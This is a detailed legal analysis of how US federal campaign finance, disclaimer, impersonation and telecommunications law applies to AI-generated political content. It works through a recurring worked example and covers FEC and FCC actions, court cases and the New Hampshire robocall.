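A "nominal fee" for an online ad doesn't count as an expenditure, but the regulations set no dollar limit for what is nominal. The disclaimer rule has no minimum price because the FEC found no basis for one in the statute, though it said it might not pursue cases involving insubstantial sums. Someone who spends $10 on promotion may therefore have to include a disclaimer but not file a report.

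Whoever pays to place the ad must include the disclaimer, even if someone else created the ad. If the opponent's campaign paid to promote one of the volunteer's posts, the campaign would be responsible for the disclaimer, not the volunteer. The platform wouldn't be responsible either, because the FEC regulates the advertiser and not the website that carries the ad. This is the clearest answer federal law gives on who is responsible for AI-made campaign content, but it applies only when someone pays. A candidate who reposts a supporter's video for free doesn't need to include a disclaimer under this rule.

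Some payments are harder to classify. The rule defines promotion as paying a website, app, device or advertising platform to increase a post's circulation, prominence or availability. A paid account subscription that raises the ranking of everything a user posts arguably fits that definition, although people wouldn't ordinarily call it buying an ad. Paying an influencer to post a message may not fit, because the money goes to a person, not the platform. In 2006 the FEC said that a committee that paid a blogger for a post had to report the payment, but the blogger did not.

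### Why expense reports reveal little about AI

Committees have to report their spending whether or not they advertise, but these reports can miss their use of AI. A staffer who drafts an attack ad with a free chatbot makes no payment to report. According to PolicyRisk, committees report their spending by category and itemise payees only above $200, so smaller payments may appear only in the totals. Generating 50,000 messages with Sol would cost less than $200.

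A spending report may list a larger payment with the AI company's name, the amount and a purpose such as "software". The entry wouldn't show whether the campaign used the model to sort a spreadsheet or to imitate an opponent's voice. Many campaigns also get AI through a consultant or as one feature of a larger product. A committee that hires a consultant generally reports what it paid the consultant, not what the consultant spent on AI. Counting the campaigns that report paying for AI therefore probably understates how many use it.

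### Proposals for wider disclosure

The best-known proposal, the Honest Ads Act, predates the current AI tools. Senators first introduced it in 2017, after Russian groups bought political ads on social media. It would extend the rules on electioneering communications to paid online ads, so an ad that attacked a candidate shortly before an election would need a disclaimer even if it avoided words like "vote against". The largest platforms would also have to keep a public file of political ads from anyone who spent more than $500 in a year. The bill, which has not become law, would close a gap for paid ads but would not cover the volunteer's unpaid posts.

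Several later proposals concern AI itself. The Congressional Research Service listed more than a dozen bills from 2021 to 2024 that dealt with deepfakes in elections through notices, reporting requirements or bans. One of them, S. 3875, would have required AI labels on certain political ads, and a Senate committee approved an amended version in May 2024. In *(Synthetic) Stump Speech*, Paget proposed a repository with information about the synthetic content in each political ad. In *Regulating Artificial Elections*, Barclay (2025) proposed mandatory AI labels along with platform tools that would alert voters in real time when political content was AI-made.

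Another option is to make committees list AI spending separately in their reports, with the name of the tool and what they used it for. This would be easy to add to a form that committees already file, and it would help researchers and journalists. But it would miss free tools, and AI is now part of so much ordinary software that campaigns would struggle to decide what to list. Because the sums are so small, the entry would have to describe how the campaign used the AI to be useful.

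The main objection to all such rules is that they burden small speakers most. Smith (2024) made this argument on behalf of the Institute for Free Speech in *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking*, which opposed a plan to require AI notices on broadcast political ads. Many campaigns and advocacy groups are small and run by volunteers. They would have to decide beforehand whether each ad needed a notice, and then deal with opponents who used the rule to demand the ad's removal. The institute also argued that the FCC's definition of AI-generated content was so broad that it could cover almost anything made on a computer.

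This objection is strong against a rule covering anyone who posts about politics, and bloggers made a very similar one to the FEC before 2006. It is much weaker against requiring one more line in the reports of a committee that already has a treasurer and files regularly. Limiting the duty to committees would spare most of the people the institute worries about, but the volunteer would not have to report anything either.

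## When AI help counts as a campaign contribution

A developer, an outside group or a supporter with a chatbot can also give a campaign free AI help. If that help legally counts as a contribution, limits and bans apply to it, and both the giver and a campaign that knowingly accepts it can be liable.

### What counts as "anything of value"

The Federal Election Campaign Act defines a contribution as a gift, loan or advance of money "or anything of value" made to influence a federal election. An in-kind contribution is goods or services that a campaign gets free or below the "usual and normal charge". That charge is the market price for goods and a commercially reasonable rate for services. If a company sells a campaign a $20,000 service for $5,000, it has contributed the other $15,000.

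In *Ready for Ron v. Federal Election Commission* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied these words to a list of people who wanted Ron DeSantis to run for president. Ready for Ron, a political committee, had spent more than $1 million collecting the names and contact details of over 200,000 people and planned to give DeSantis the list for free. The committee argued that the list was a petition and therefore political speech, but the court agreed with the FEC that it was a contact list and an in-kind contribution. The committee estimated that such contacts sold for about five cents each, so the list reached the $3,300 contribution limit of the time at 66,000 names.

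Calling the gift a petition made no difference, because campaigns ordinarily pay for contact lists. Its value was the market price, not the $1 million the committee had spent. By analogy, AI-written text is worth what a campaign would normally pay for it, which may be much more than it cost to generate. The volunteer's 50,000 messages cost between $7.50 and $600 in AI fees, but if consultants charged 20 cents a message, the same work would be worth $10,000. That difference should shrink as AI lowers what consultants can charge.

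FEC officials have disagreed about whether favours with no market price can count as contributions. In *Statement of Reasons*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024) explained their votes in a case about an open letter from 51 former intelligence officials, which suggested that news reports about Hunter Biden's laptop were Russian disinformation. A Biden campaign adviser had spoken to the letter's author beforehand. The commissioners unanimously dismissed the complaints, but these three, all Republicans, argued that "anything of value" covers only goods and services with a market price. The FEC's lawyers favoured a broader, case-by-case reading. Paid AI services have price lists, so they count under either reading. The disagreement matters more for something nobody sells, such as a slant in a public chatbot's answers.

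### Who may give, and who counts as a volunteer

In the 2025–26 election cycle an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately. A corporation can't give a candidate anything, in money or in kind. *Citizens United* allowed corporations to spend independently on elections but left this ban in place. Most AI developers are corporations, so even a small gift of paid AI services from one to a candidate is a legal problem.

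Corporations may give to super PACs that don't coordinate with candidates. A developer could donate AI access to such a super PAC, which would have to report the donation. However, a separate ban stops federal contractors from contributing even to super PACs, and several large AI developers have held federal contracts.

The Act doesn't count a volunteer's unpaid services to a campaign as a contribution, however valuable they are. An engineer who spends her evenings building a campaign's chatbot hasn't made a contribution, even if she normally charges $200 an hour. If her employer pays her for those hours, the employer has generally made a contribution.

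The volunteer exemption covers a person's work but not what they buy for the campaign. An AI model isn't an individual, so it can't volunteer. When a supporter makes an ad with a paid AI tool, the supporter's time is exempt but the tool's fee may not be. The FEC's internet exemption covers many of these fees, but only for unpaid online activity.

### Four kinds of AI help

Under the regulation, a campaign that uses the free version of a public chatbot receives no contribution, because the usual and normal charge is nothing. But if the developer lifted the free version's usage limits for one campaign, it would be giving that campaign something other customers have to buy.

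A developer that gives a campaign free or discounted premium access normally makes an illegal corporate contribution. If 100 staff accounts usually cost $25 a month each and the developer provides them free for six months, the contribution is $15,000. A discount is lawful if the developer offers it to comparable customers on the same terms, as with an ordinary free trial or a bulk price.

The harder question is whether a developer may offer a special deal to all campaigns. The FEC has considered similar offers in advisory opinions, which are formal answers to people who ask whether a plan is legal:

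- In 1996 it told CompuServe, an early online service, not to give free accounts to federal candidates, although the company planned to offer them to candidates of every party.
- In 2018 it let Microsoft give political customers extra account security at no additional charge, because the company had commercial reasons to protect its reputation.
- In 2022 it let Google run a free pilot programme that kept eligible campaigns' e-mails out of Gmail's usual spam filtering, again because Google had commercial reasons and offered the same terms to all eligible committees.

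Treating the parties equally helps but may not be enough. Free protection against hacked AI accounts would resemble Microsoft's offer. Free use of an expensive model to write speeches and ads would be closer to CompuServe's, because the developer would be giving away the product it sells. These are only analogies, and a developer with a different plan would need its own opinion to be safe. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained, a favourable opinion protects the person who asked and anyone doing the same thing, and it takes four votes to issue one.

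The third case, in which a developer tunes a model to favour a candidate, depends on who gets the model. If the developer builds a private version for the campaign, trained on the candidate's speeches and platform, that is a service other customers pay for. Providing it for free would be an in-kind contribution, for the same reason that free premium access would be.

The law is much less clear if the developer changes its public chatbot to speak well of one candidate to everybody. If the developer does this on its own initiative, it is arguably speaking or spending independently, which corporations may do. If the campaign asked for the change, the Act's rule on coordinated spending could make the cost a corporate contribution. The developer could reply that favourable answers have no market price because nobody sells them. That reply would be weaker if the developer sold political advertising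 in the chatbot, since its advertising rates would give the favourable answers an obvious price.

The FEC has been reluctant to treat a technology company's handling of political content as a contribution. In 2021 it dismissed complaints that Twitter had helped Joe Biden by restricting links to the Hunter Biden laptop story, and in 2023 it dismissed a Republican complaint about Gmail's spam filter. Both companies gave commercial reasons for their actions. A developer accused of slanting its model would probably do the same, and could add that the slant came from the training data rather than a decision to help anyone. An e-mail from a campaign asking for more favourable answers would be much stronger evidence than the answers themselves. Even with such an e-mail, neither the Act nor the regulations settle how to value the help.

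Finally, a supporter may give a campaign finished ads made with AI. The supporter's unpaid time is exempt. If the ads are for unpaid online use, the AI fees are probably exempt too. If the campaign puts the ads on television, the internet exemption is harder to apply, and $600 in AI fees would probably be an in-kind contribution. The contribution would be lawful because it is far below the $3,500 limit, but the campaign would have to report it. If the supporter's company made the ads with its own staff and equipment, the ban on corporate contributions would apply.

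The volunteer exemption probably also means the campaign doesn't have to count the ad at its full market price, because most of what the supporter added to the AI fee was labour, which the Act exempts. But a model may have done nearly all the work, so the FEC could value the ad at what a campaign would normally pay for it. When an individual made the ad, valuing it below market price seems the better reading, because the exemption has never depended on how long the work took.

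### When an outside message counts as coordinated

An outsider doesn't have to hand anything over to make a contribution. If someone pays for a message after arranging it with a campaign, federal law can treat the payment as a gift to that campaign. The FEC uses a three-part test for these coordinated communications, and a message must meet every part:

- Payment: someone other than the campaign paid for at least part of the message.
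- Content: the message is an electioneering communication, or a public communication of a specified kind. The main kinds are messages that expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat, republish campaign material, or refer to a House or Senate candidate in the relevant area within 90 days of an election.
- Conduct: the campaign requested or suggested the message, agreed to the payer's suggestion, took a material part in decisions about it, or had substantial discussions with the payer about the campaign's plans or needs.

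The conduct part can also apply when the campaign and the payer never talk. A shared consultant is enough if it recently did certain work for the campaign and then uses the campaign's private plans to make the payer's ad. AI could make this easier to do by accident. Suppose a consultant trains a model on a campaign's internal polling and strategy, then uses it to write ads for a super PAC. The ads might reflect the campaign's plans even if no employee repeated them. The FEC's rules protect consultants that keep such clients separate with a proper firewall, and a sensible firewall would now have to cover models and stored chats as well as staff.

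Using the same public chatbot doesn't make two clients' messages coordinated unless the system passes one client's private information to the other.

### The dispute over Correct the Record

Unpaid online posts fail the content part of the test because they aren't public communications. In 2015, a super PAC called Correct the Record tried to build its whole operation on that exception. Judge Pillard, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, described the allegation that the group spent close to $6 million in coordination with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign without reporting any of it as a contribution (*Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission*, 2024).

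The money allegedly paid for a 30-person "war room" during Clinton's testimony to Congress about Benghazi, a poll during a Democratic debate, and a programme to book her supporters on radio and television. Correct the Record also announced that it would spend more than $1 million on a team to answer Clinton's critics online. It argued that all this spending went into unpaid internet content and was therefore exempt.

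The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in 2016. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but the four sitting commissioners split two to two, and the agency dismissed the complaint. The two who opposed an investigation believed that every cost of producing an unpaid post was exempt, including staff time, travel, consultants and actors. They didn't require the group accused in the complaint to separate these costs from its other overheads. When the appeals judges asked what limit this reading had, the FEC's lawyer answered that in this area "we are not big on limits".

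In July 2024 the court rejected that reading, using the debate poll as an example. A poll that a group commissions for a candidate is ordinarily a contribution, and posting the results on a blog doesn't change that. Otherwise a group could avoid the contribution limits on almost anything by writing about it online. The court also found that the commissioners had been unreasonable to doubt that the other spending was coordinated, because Correct the Record had announced that it was working with the campaign.

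The court left the exemption for the posts themselves intact. The Campaign Legal Center hadn't challenged it, and apparently accepted that some production costs, such as making a video for the internet, were exempt too. The judges sent the case back to the FEC to decide which costs the exemption should cover.

The FEC never drew it. *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Motion to Hold Appeal in Abeyance* (Malloy and McAllen, 2025) gives the Campaign Legal Center's account of what followed. In October 2024 the commissioners voted 5 to 1 to dismiss the complaint again, and several later explained the dismissal as prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to choose which cases to pursue. In January 2025 a district judge ruled that the FEC had thereby complied with the court's order. The ruling also blocked the Campaign Legal Center from suing Correct the Record and the Clinton campaign directly, because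 the Act permits such a suit only if the FEC fails to comply.

The Campaign Legal Center appealed, and the FEC's *Court cases* still listed the case as active in August 2026. The appeal depends largely on *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*, in which the full appeals court agreed to reconsider whether judges can review such discretionary dismissals. The FEC's page on that case listed no ruling from the full court that month.

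The missing line matters most for AI when a super PAC pays for a model to write unpaid posts and plans them with a campaign. The cost of using the model resembles the cost of making an online video, which even the Campaign Legal Center seemed to accept was exempt. But it also resembles a writer's wages, and Pillard noted that the FEC's own explanation of the rule treats a committee's payments to people who post online as expenditures. The stronger argument for exemption is that the model's text is the post itself, whereas a poll has other uses. A custom model that the campaign could also use for speeches, research and fundraising would be much harder to exempt.

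AI has also made this work cheaper. Correct the Record planned to spend more than $1 million on people who would argue with Clinton's critics. A group could now generate a similar volume of replies for a few hundred dollars. Even under a strict rule that counted production costs, the reportable contribution would be very small, although the campaign might value the replies just as much.

### What the 2026 ruling on party spending changed

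Political parties used to face special limits on what they could spend in coordination with their candidates. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026) struck down those limits six to three on June 30. The limits for a national party committee had been $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and up to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate.

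Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the government may limit campaign money only to prevent "quid pro quo" corruption, in which an official trades favours for money, or the appearance of such corruption. Defenders of the limits argued that without them, a donor could get around the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving to the party instead. The majority answered that other rules already dealt with this. The law still caps what donors give to candidates, requires parties and candidates to disclose their finances, and
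counts a gift to a party as a gift to a candidate if the donor directs it to that candidate.

A party can now hire an AI company, plan the messages with the candidate's campaign, and spend as much as it likes on making and placing them. The change matters more for placing messages than for writing them, because generating 50,000 messages for $600 would never have come close to the old House limit, but a large advertising campaign or a team of engineers could have.

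The ruling doesn't help the other people in the worked example. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties*, the existing restrictions on coordinated spending by individuals, PACs and super PACs remain. The ban on corporate contributions also remains, and a developer can't avoid it by giving free AI services to a national party. A donor who gives a party money on the condition that it buys AI ads for a named candidate has made a contribution to that candidate. The majority treated the limits on gifts to candidates as one reason the party limits were unnecessary.

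### Praise and republication in the worked example

The opponent's campaign doesn't coordinate with the volunteer merely by praising the 50,000 messages afterwards. The conduct part of the coordination test concerns how a message came about, and the campaign did nothing until the messages were already online. The messages also don't meet the content part of the test, and the internet exemption protects the volunteer as an individual.

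That exemption applies even to coordinated work, so the unpaid posts wouldn't become a contribution if a staffer had e-mailed themes to the volunteer beforehand. The e-mail would still be useful evidence in a defamation case or any other case that depends on whether the campaign took part.

The answer changes if the volunteer spends $500 promoting posts that tell people to vote against the candidate. If the staffer suggested this, the promoted posts meet all three parts of the test, and the $500 is an in-kind contribution to the opponent's campaign rather than an independent expenditure. Even with the whole AI bill added, the total would be well below the $3,500 limit, so the volunteer could lawfully give it. The campaign would have to report it as both a contribution received and an expenditure.

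The timing of the praise can matter too. If the campaign tells the volunteer "these are great, please keep going" halfway through, it has arguably requested the later messages. That remark could harm the campaign once the volunteer starts paying for promotion.

If the campaign reposts the messages for free, that doesn't turn them into a contribution. If it pays to promote them or copies them into its own ads, it is making its own expenditure and has to follow the disclaimer and reporting rules. It will also find it much harder to argue that the content was somebody else's, particularly if it already knows that the claim about the candidate is false.

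Under the FEC's republication rule, an outsider who pays to spread material that a campaign prepared is generally making a contribution, even without talking to the campaign. The campaign is treated as having received that contribution only if the two coordinated. If the volunteer had pasted the opponent's leaflets into the chatbot, asked for 50,000 variations and paid to promote them, any copied passages could count, because the rule covers republication "in whole or in part". It's uncertain whether a thorough AI paraphrase would count, because it would express the campaign's ideas in different words.

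### Foreign models, developers and users

Federal law bans foreign nationals from making contributions or expenditures in federal, state and local elections, and bans anyone from knowingly accepting such contributions. Foreign nationals include foreign governments, companies organised or based abroad, and people who are not US citizens, US nationals or lawful permanent residents. The ban also covers contributions to super PACs, unlike the federal ban on corporate contributions.

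Whether the ban on foreign contributions applies depends on who gives the help, not where the model comes from. A campaign that pays the normal price for a Chinese video generator is buying a product, not receiving a contribution. Downloading a foreign model that is free to everyone isn't receiving a contribution either. But if the foreign developer gives the campaign a special discount or builds it a free custom version, the gift is illegal whatever its size. A U.S.-based company that only rents a foreign model at the market price and sells its own service runs less risk of violating this ban, but the ban on corporate contributions still applies to it.

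Foreign individuals can do more than foreign companies, because the volunteer exemption isn't limited to Americans. In 2014 the FEC told Make Your Laws PAC that a foreign national could contribute unpaid work such as graphics and website code. By analogy, a foreign student could write a campaign's social media posts with a free chatbot. It would be illegal for the student to help decide how the campaign spends its money or to pay for ads that urge people to vote for the candidate.

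If the volunteer in the worked example were a foreign citizen living abroad, the 50,000 posts might still fall outside the ban. The internet exemption refers to an "individual" without mentioning citizenship, so on a literal reading the volunteer's unpaid posts are neither contributions nor expenditures. An operation that a foreign government funds would have a far weaker claim to the exemption, because it isn't an individual's unpaid activity.

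The ban also doesn't cover everything a foreign national might pay for. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a special three-judge court upheld the ban but read it as applying to contributions and to spending on express advocacy, not to spending on political issues more generally. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. A foreigner who pays to promote the message "defeat the candidate" breaks the law, but one who pays to promote a false claim that the candidate took bribes, without mentioning the election, is more likely to fall outside this ban.

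## Federal rules against impersonating candidates

The Federal Election Campaign Act mostly concerns money, but one section, 52 U.S.C. § 30124, contains two bans on fraudulent misrepresentation. Both concern people who pose as somebody else, and neither makes it illegal to lie about a candidate.

### The two bans and whom they leave out

The first ban applies to candidates for federal office, their employees and their legal agents. They may not present themselves, or an organisation they control, as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) repeats the agency's definition of a damaging message as one "intended to suppress votes" for the candidate or party it impersonates. The FEC's example of a violation is a candidate who sends out a damaging letter and falsely attributes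 it to an opponent.

The second ban applies to everyone, but it only prohibits pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions. In *FEC v. Novacek* (2010), a federal court in Texas found that the founder of the "Republican Victory Committee" had broken this ban by presenting the group as an official arm of the Republican Party while raising nearly $50,000. A group that is honest about who it is but lies about how it will spend the money doesn't violate the ban.

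Neither ban applies when a super PAC, a non-profit or a private citizen clones a candidate's voice to tell the candidate's supporters to stay at home. The first applies only if the impersonator is a rival candidate or works for one, and the second doesn't apply because the message doesn't ask for money.

The volunteer in the worked example falls into this gap, even if some of the 50,000 posts appeared to come from the targeted candidate. The answer would change if the fake posts asked for donations, or if the opponent's campaign had authorised the volunteer to act for it. A staffer's e-mail suggesting themes probably wouldn't count as that authorisation.

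### The petition for an AI rule

In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC to write a rule applying the first ban to deliberately deceptive AI content. The proposed rule would have barred campaigns from fraudulently misrepresenting an opponent through false AI content unless they clearly labeled the content as AI-generated and the events as not real. The FEC voted unanimously to invite comments and received more than 2,000. On September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, it decided not to write a rule.

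The FEC instead voted five to one to adopt an interpretive rule, a statement of how an agency reads existing law. The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes section 30124 as "technology neutral". The same legal test applies whether a person commits the fraud with AI, a forged signature or an altered photograph. The rule does not bind the FEC or the public, and it creates no new duties. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that the agency will apply the law to specific technologies case by case.

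The commissioners interpreted this outcome very differently. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC at the time, argued that it had no power to regulate deceptive AI ads as such. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, he wrote that Congress banned two kinds of impersonation and gave the agency no general authority over fraud in campaigns. A fake video of an opponent is closer to defamation, which state courts handle. The rule Public Citizen wanted would not have bound outside groups, as Public Citizen had acknowledged.

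Cooksey also gave practical reasons. The FEC had no technical expertise in AI, had never considered an enforcement case or advisory opinion involving it, and would have struggled to distinguish deception from parody. Campaigns had also used faked material long before AI. In 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former Communist Party leader, and Tydings lost his seat. Cooksey's argument that AI was still rare in federal campaigns is weaker now, since candidates and their supporters used it openly in 2026, but his argument about legal authority doesn't depend on how common AI is.

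Two Democratic commissioners presented the same vote as a step towards regulation. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) wrote that the ban already applies to misrepresentation using AI and that the interpretive rule made this clear in time for the election. They considered the rule a small part of the solution and hoped Congress would do more. They were particularly worried about false messages aimed at specific groups, such as Black voters or people in swing states.

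### An ad that names its sponsor

Suppose a campaign uses AI to generate the voice and picture in a video that appears to show the opposing candidate promising to abolish Social Security. The candidate never said it, but the video carries a proper disclaimer naming the campaign's committee as its sponsor.

On Cooksey's reading, this ad doesn't violate section 30124. The campaign has invented a statement by its opponent but hasn't pretended that the opponent made the ad. Past FEC decisions support that reading. In one case the agency cleared a satirical mailer from the National Republican Congressional Committee that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source. In another it cleared a website attacking a candidate named Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad was behind it.

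Lindenbaum and Broussard didn't say how they would treat such an ad. Agreeing that the ban covers AI doesn't settle whether this use is the kind of fraud it describes. The best argument for treating it as fraud is that a cloned voice, like the falsely attributed letter in the FEC's example, attributes damaging words to an opponent, and many viewers would believe the opponent had spoken them.

The letter deceives readers about who sent it, while the ad deceives viewers only about what the candidate said. The statute forbids people to misrepresent *themselves* as speaking for someone else. The interpretive rule, which Lindenbaum and Broussard supported, likewise depends on whether the person fraudulently claims to be acting for another candidate or party. Cooksey's reading is therefore better for an ad that clearly names its sponsor, even though it leaves voters exposed to a convincing fake.

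A disclaimer protects the campaign only if people can find it. In 2000 the congressional campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a California Republican, mailed a letter criticising her Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of its true source was in very small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. An AI video with a barely legible disclaimer could break the same law, but only if the rest of the video suggested that the opponent or the opponent's party had made it.

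A supporter can repost ten seconds of the fake speech online without the disclaimer. Viewers then can't tell that a rival campaign made the clip, yet that campaign identified itself properly in the original video, and the first ban doesn't cover the supporter.

If the opponent's campaign instead used the cloned voice in a phone call telling the candidate's own supporters not to vote, it would probably break section 30124 under both readings, because the call would pretend to come from the candidate and would be meant to suppress votes. An outside group could make the same call without breaking that section.

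### An enforcement agency without enough members

Even a clear violation has been hard to punish, because since May 1, 2025, the FEC has lacked the four commissioners it needs to act. *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service report (Garrett, 2025), describes the departures. Cooksey resigned in January 2025. President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, at the end of that month, although Weintraub and several senators disputed his authority to do so. Allen Dickerson left in April and Trey Trainor in October. That left Lindenbaum and Broussard, who can't open an investigation, approve a settlement, write a rule or issue an advisory opinion on their own.

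Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee approved them on a party-line vote on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, and Greenwood expected it to confirm both (2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

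Confirmation would bring the FEC to exactly four members, two from each party, so a single commissioner could block most major decisions. The agency could again investigate complaints. *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (Gordon and Svoboda, 2026) notes that the agency could also defend itself in court again. It would start with more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

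Broussard (2026) explained in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that FEC lawyers still accepted complaints and recommended whether the commissioners should find reason to believe that somebody broke the law. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on those recommendations. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reported zero FEC fines for fiscal year 2026 and said some complaints could plausibly wait until 2029 or later.

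The law remained in force, and the Justice Department can bring criminal cases without the FEC. But it generally has to prove that a person broke campaign finance law knowingly and wilfully. Prosecution is a realistic option against a campaign that plans a fake fundraising appeal, but it is much less useful against one that sincerely believed its AI ad was lawful, especially when the FEC's chairman had published a reading of the law that supported that belief.

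A private lawsuit is also possible, but the process is slow. If the FEC doesn't act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the agency. A judge who finds the delay unlawful can give the FEC 30 days to act. If it still does nothing, the complainant can sue the accused person or group directly.

The missing quorum makes the first part of this route easier because the FEC needs four votes to defend itself, just as it does to investigate. CREW's *There's a silver lining to a paralyzed FEC* treated this requirement as a safeguard Congress built in against understaffing. In its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the FEC told one court in April 2026 that it had no authority to argue the merits of a case. In *Bernegger v. FEC*, another suit over an unanswered complaint, the court recorded a default in June (FEC, 2026). The plaintiff in *Seegers v. FEC* (2026) obtained a default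 in July and then asked the judge to start the 30-day clock.

A default judgment against the FEC doesn't guarantee that a suit against the accused will succeed. The Campaign Legal Center won such a judgment over its complaint about a group called 45Committee, and a district court then allowed it to sue the group, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc* (2024). That suit failed because the FEC had voted on the complaint, even though the vote deadlocked. The FEC can't hold such a vote without a quorum, but whether that strengthens the case for private suits is disputed. SMP (2026), a super PAC that supports Democratic Senate candidates, argued in May that the lack of a quorum makes court review necessary, while the National Republican Senatorial Committee wanted its case dismissed.

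None of this is fast enough to help a candidate before an election. If a campaign impersonated an opponent on October 1 and the opponent complained to the FEC that day, the opponent couldn't sue the agency until late January.

### Calls and broadcasts

The FCC has acted more directly than the FEC, but only within the industries it regulates. Peck's *Deepfake Crackdowns* describes the agency's February 8, 2024 ruling that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That 1991 law restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. A campaign generally needs a person's prior consent to make such a call to a mobile phone, but it may make a limited number to home landlines without consent. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

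The law already covered recordings, so the FCC's ruling matters most for AI systems that talk with voters live. It prevents a campaign from arguing that such a system is neither a recording nor an artificial voice. The ruling doesn't forbid impersonation as such. A call is illegal because the person called didn't consent to it, regardless of whose voice it imitates. District courts hearing private suits also don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law, as the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A judge would probably still agree with the FCC, since it is hard to describe a synthetic voice as anything but artificial.

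The ruling doesn't help the candidate in the worked example, because the volunteer's messages are written posts on social networks. It also doesn't apply to the text conversations that companies such as Convos sell to campaigns.

In May 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, proposed requiring AI labels on television and radio political ads that contain AI-generated content, whether a candidate or an outside group paid for them. The FCC published the proposal that summer but hasn't adopted it. Petro and Bartlett's *AI in Political Advertising* sets out the objections. Commissioner Brendan Carr, who became chairman in 2025, complained that the rule would apply to broadcasters but not to the streaming services that compete with them. Cooksey wrote that only the FEC could decide what notices federal law requires on political ads. He also believed that the FEC had no power to make rules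 specifically for deceptive AI ads, so his positions together would have left the matter to Congress and the states.

Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbids broadcasters and cable operators to censor ads that a legally qualified candidate or the candidate's committee pays for. Because they can't refuse the content, they are immune from civil liability for it. If the opponent's campaign bought airtime for the fake Social Security video, a station couldn't reject it for being false, and the targeted candidate would have to pursue the campaign rather than the station.

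If a super PAC bought time for the same video, the station could turn it down. The station could also be liable for airing it, so a letter from the targeted candidate's lawyer might well persuade the station to stop. A fake is therefore easier to keep off television when it comes from an outside group than from the rival candidate. The rule doesn't apply to social networks, which may remove the video in either case.

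Section 315 may also override state laws that would require stations to add AI labels to candidates' ads. Petro and Bartlett thought such laws were more likely to survive when applied to ads from outside groups.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message urged them not to vote in the primary and to "save" their vote for November. Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

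At least four parties contributed to the call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered it. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, made the audio with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. He said that Kramer paid him $150 and that the work took less than 20 minutes. Lingo Telecom, a carrier, put the calls onto the telephone network after another company had arranged to send them.

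Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied involvement and Kramer said he had acted alone. To apply the first ban in section 30124, the FEC would probably have had to show that he made the call as Phillips's legal agent. The second ban didn't apply, because the call didn't ask for money.

The FCC had a simpler case. It proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and confirmed it in September. The FCC relied on laws against misleading caller ID, as Petro and Bartlett explain, so the fine didn't depend on the ruling about AI voices, which came 18 days after the calls. Kramer's offence was displaying Sullivan's number to deceive people. He could have faced the same fine if he had hired a person to imitate Biden. The FCC would have had no case if he had posted the audio on a social network, because there would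 have been no caller ID to falsify.

Lingo's liability also arose from the caller ID. Carriers attach a digital rating to each call that indicates how sure they are that the caller may use the number shown, and Lingo gave these calls the highest rating without properly checking. It hadn't written the message and had no reason to listen to it, but it had a specific duty to check the caller's right to use the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to verify its customers more carefully. Social networks have no comparable federal duty to verify who is behind an account before it posts about an election.

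New Hampshire's prosecutors instead charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. At his trial in June 2025 he admitted arranging the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the Democratic National Committee hadn't approved its date. They also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden wasn't on the ballot. The jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

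Juries don't explain their verdicts, so the acquittal doesn't establish that such calls are legal in New Hampshire. But it illustrates how much a criminal case can depend on definitions written long before voice cloning. The defendant admitted what he had done, and the state had a recording and thousands of recipients, yet the defence could still contest whether there had been an election or a candidate, neither of which the FCC had to prove.

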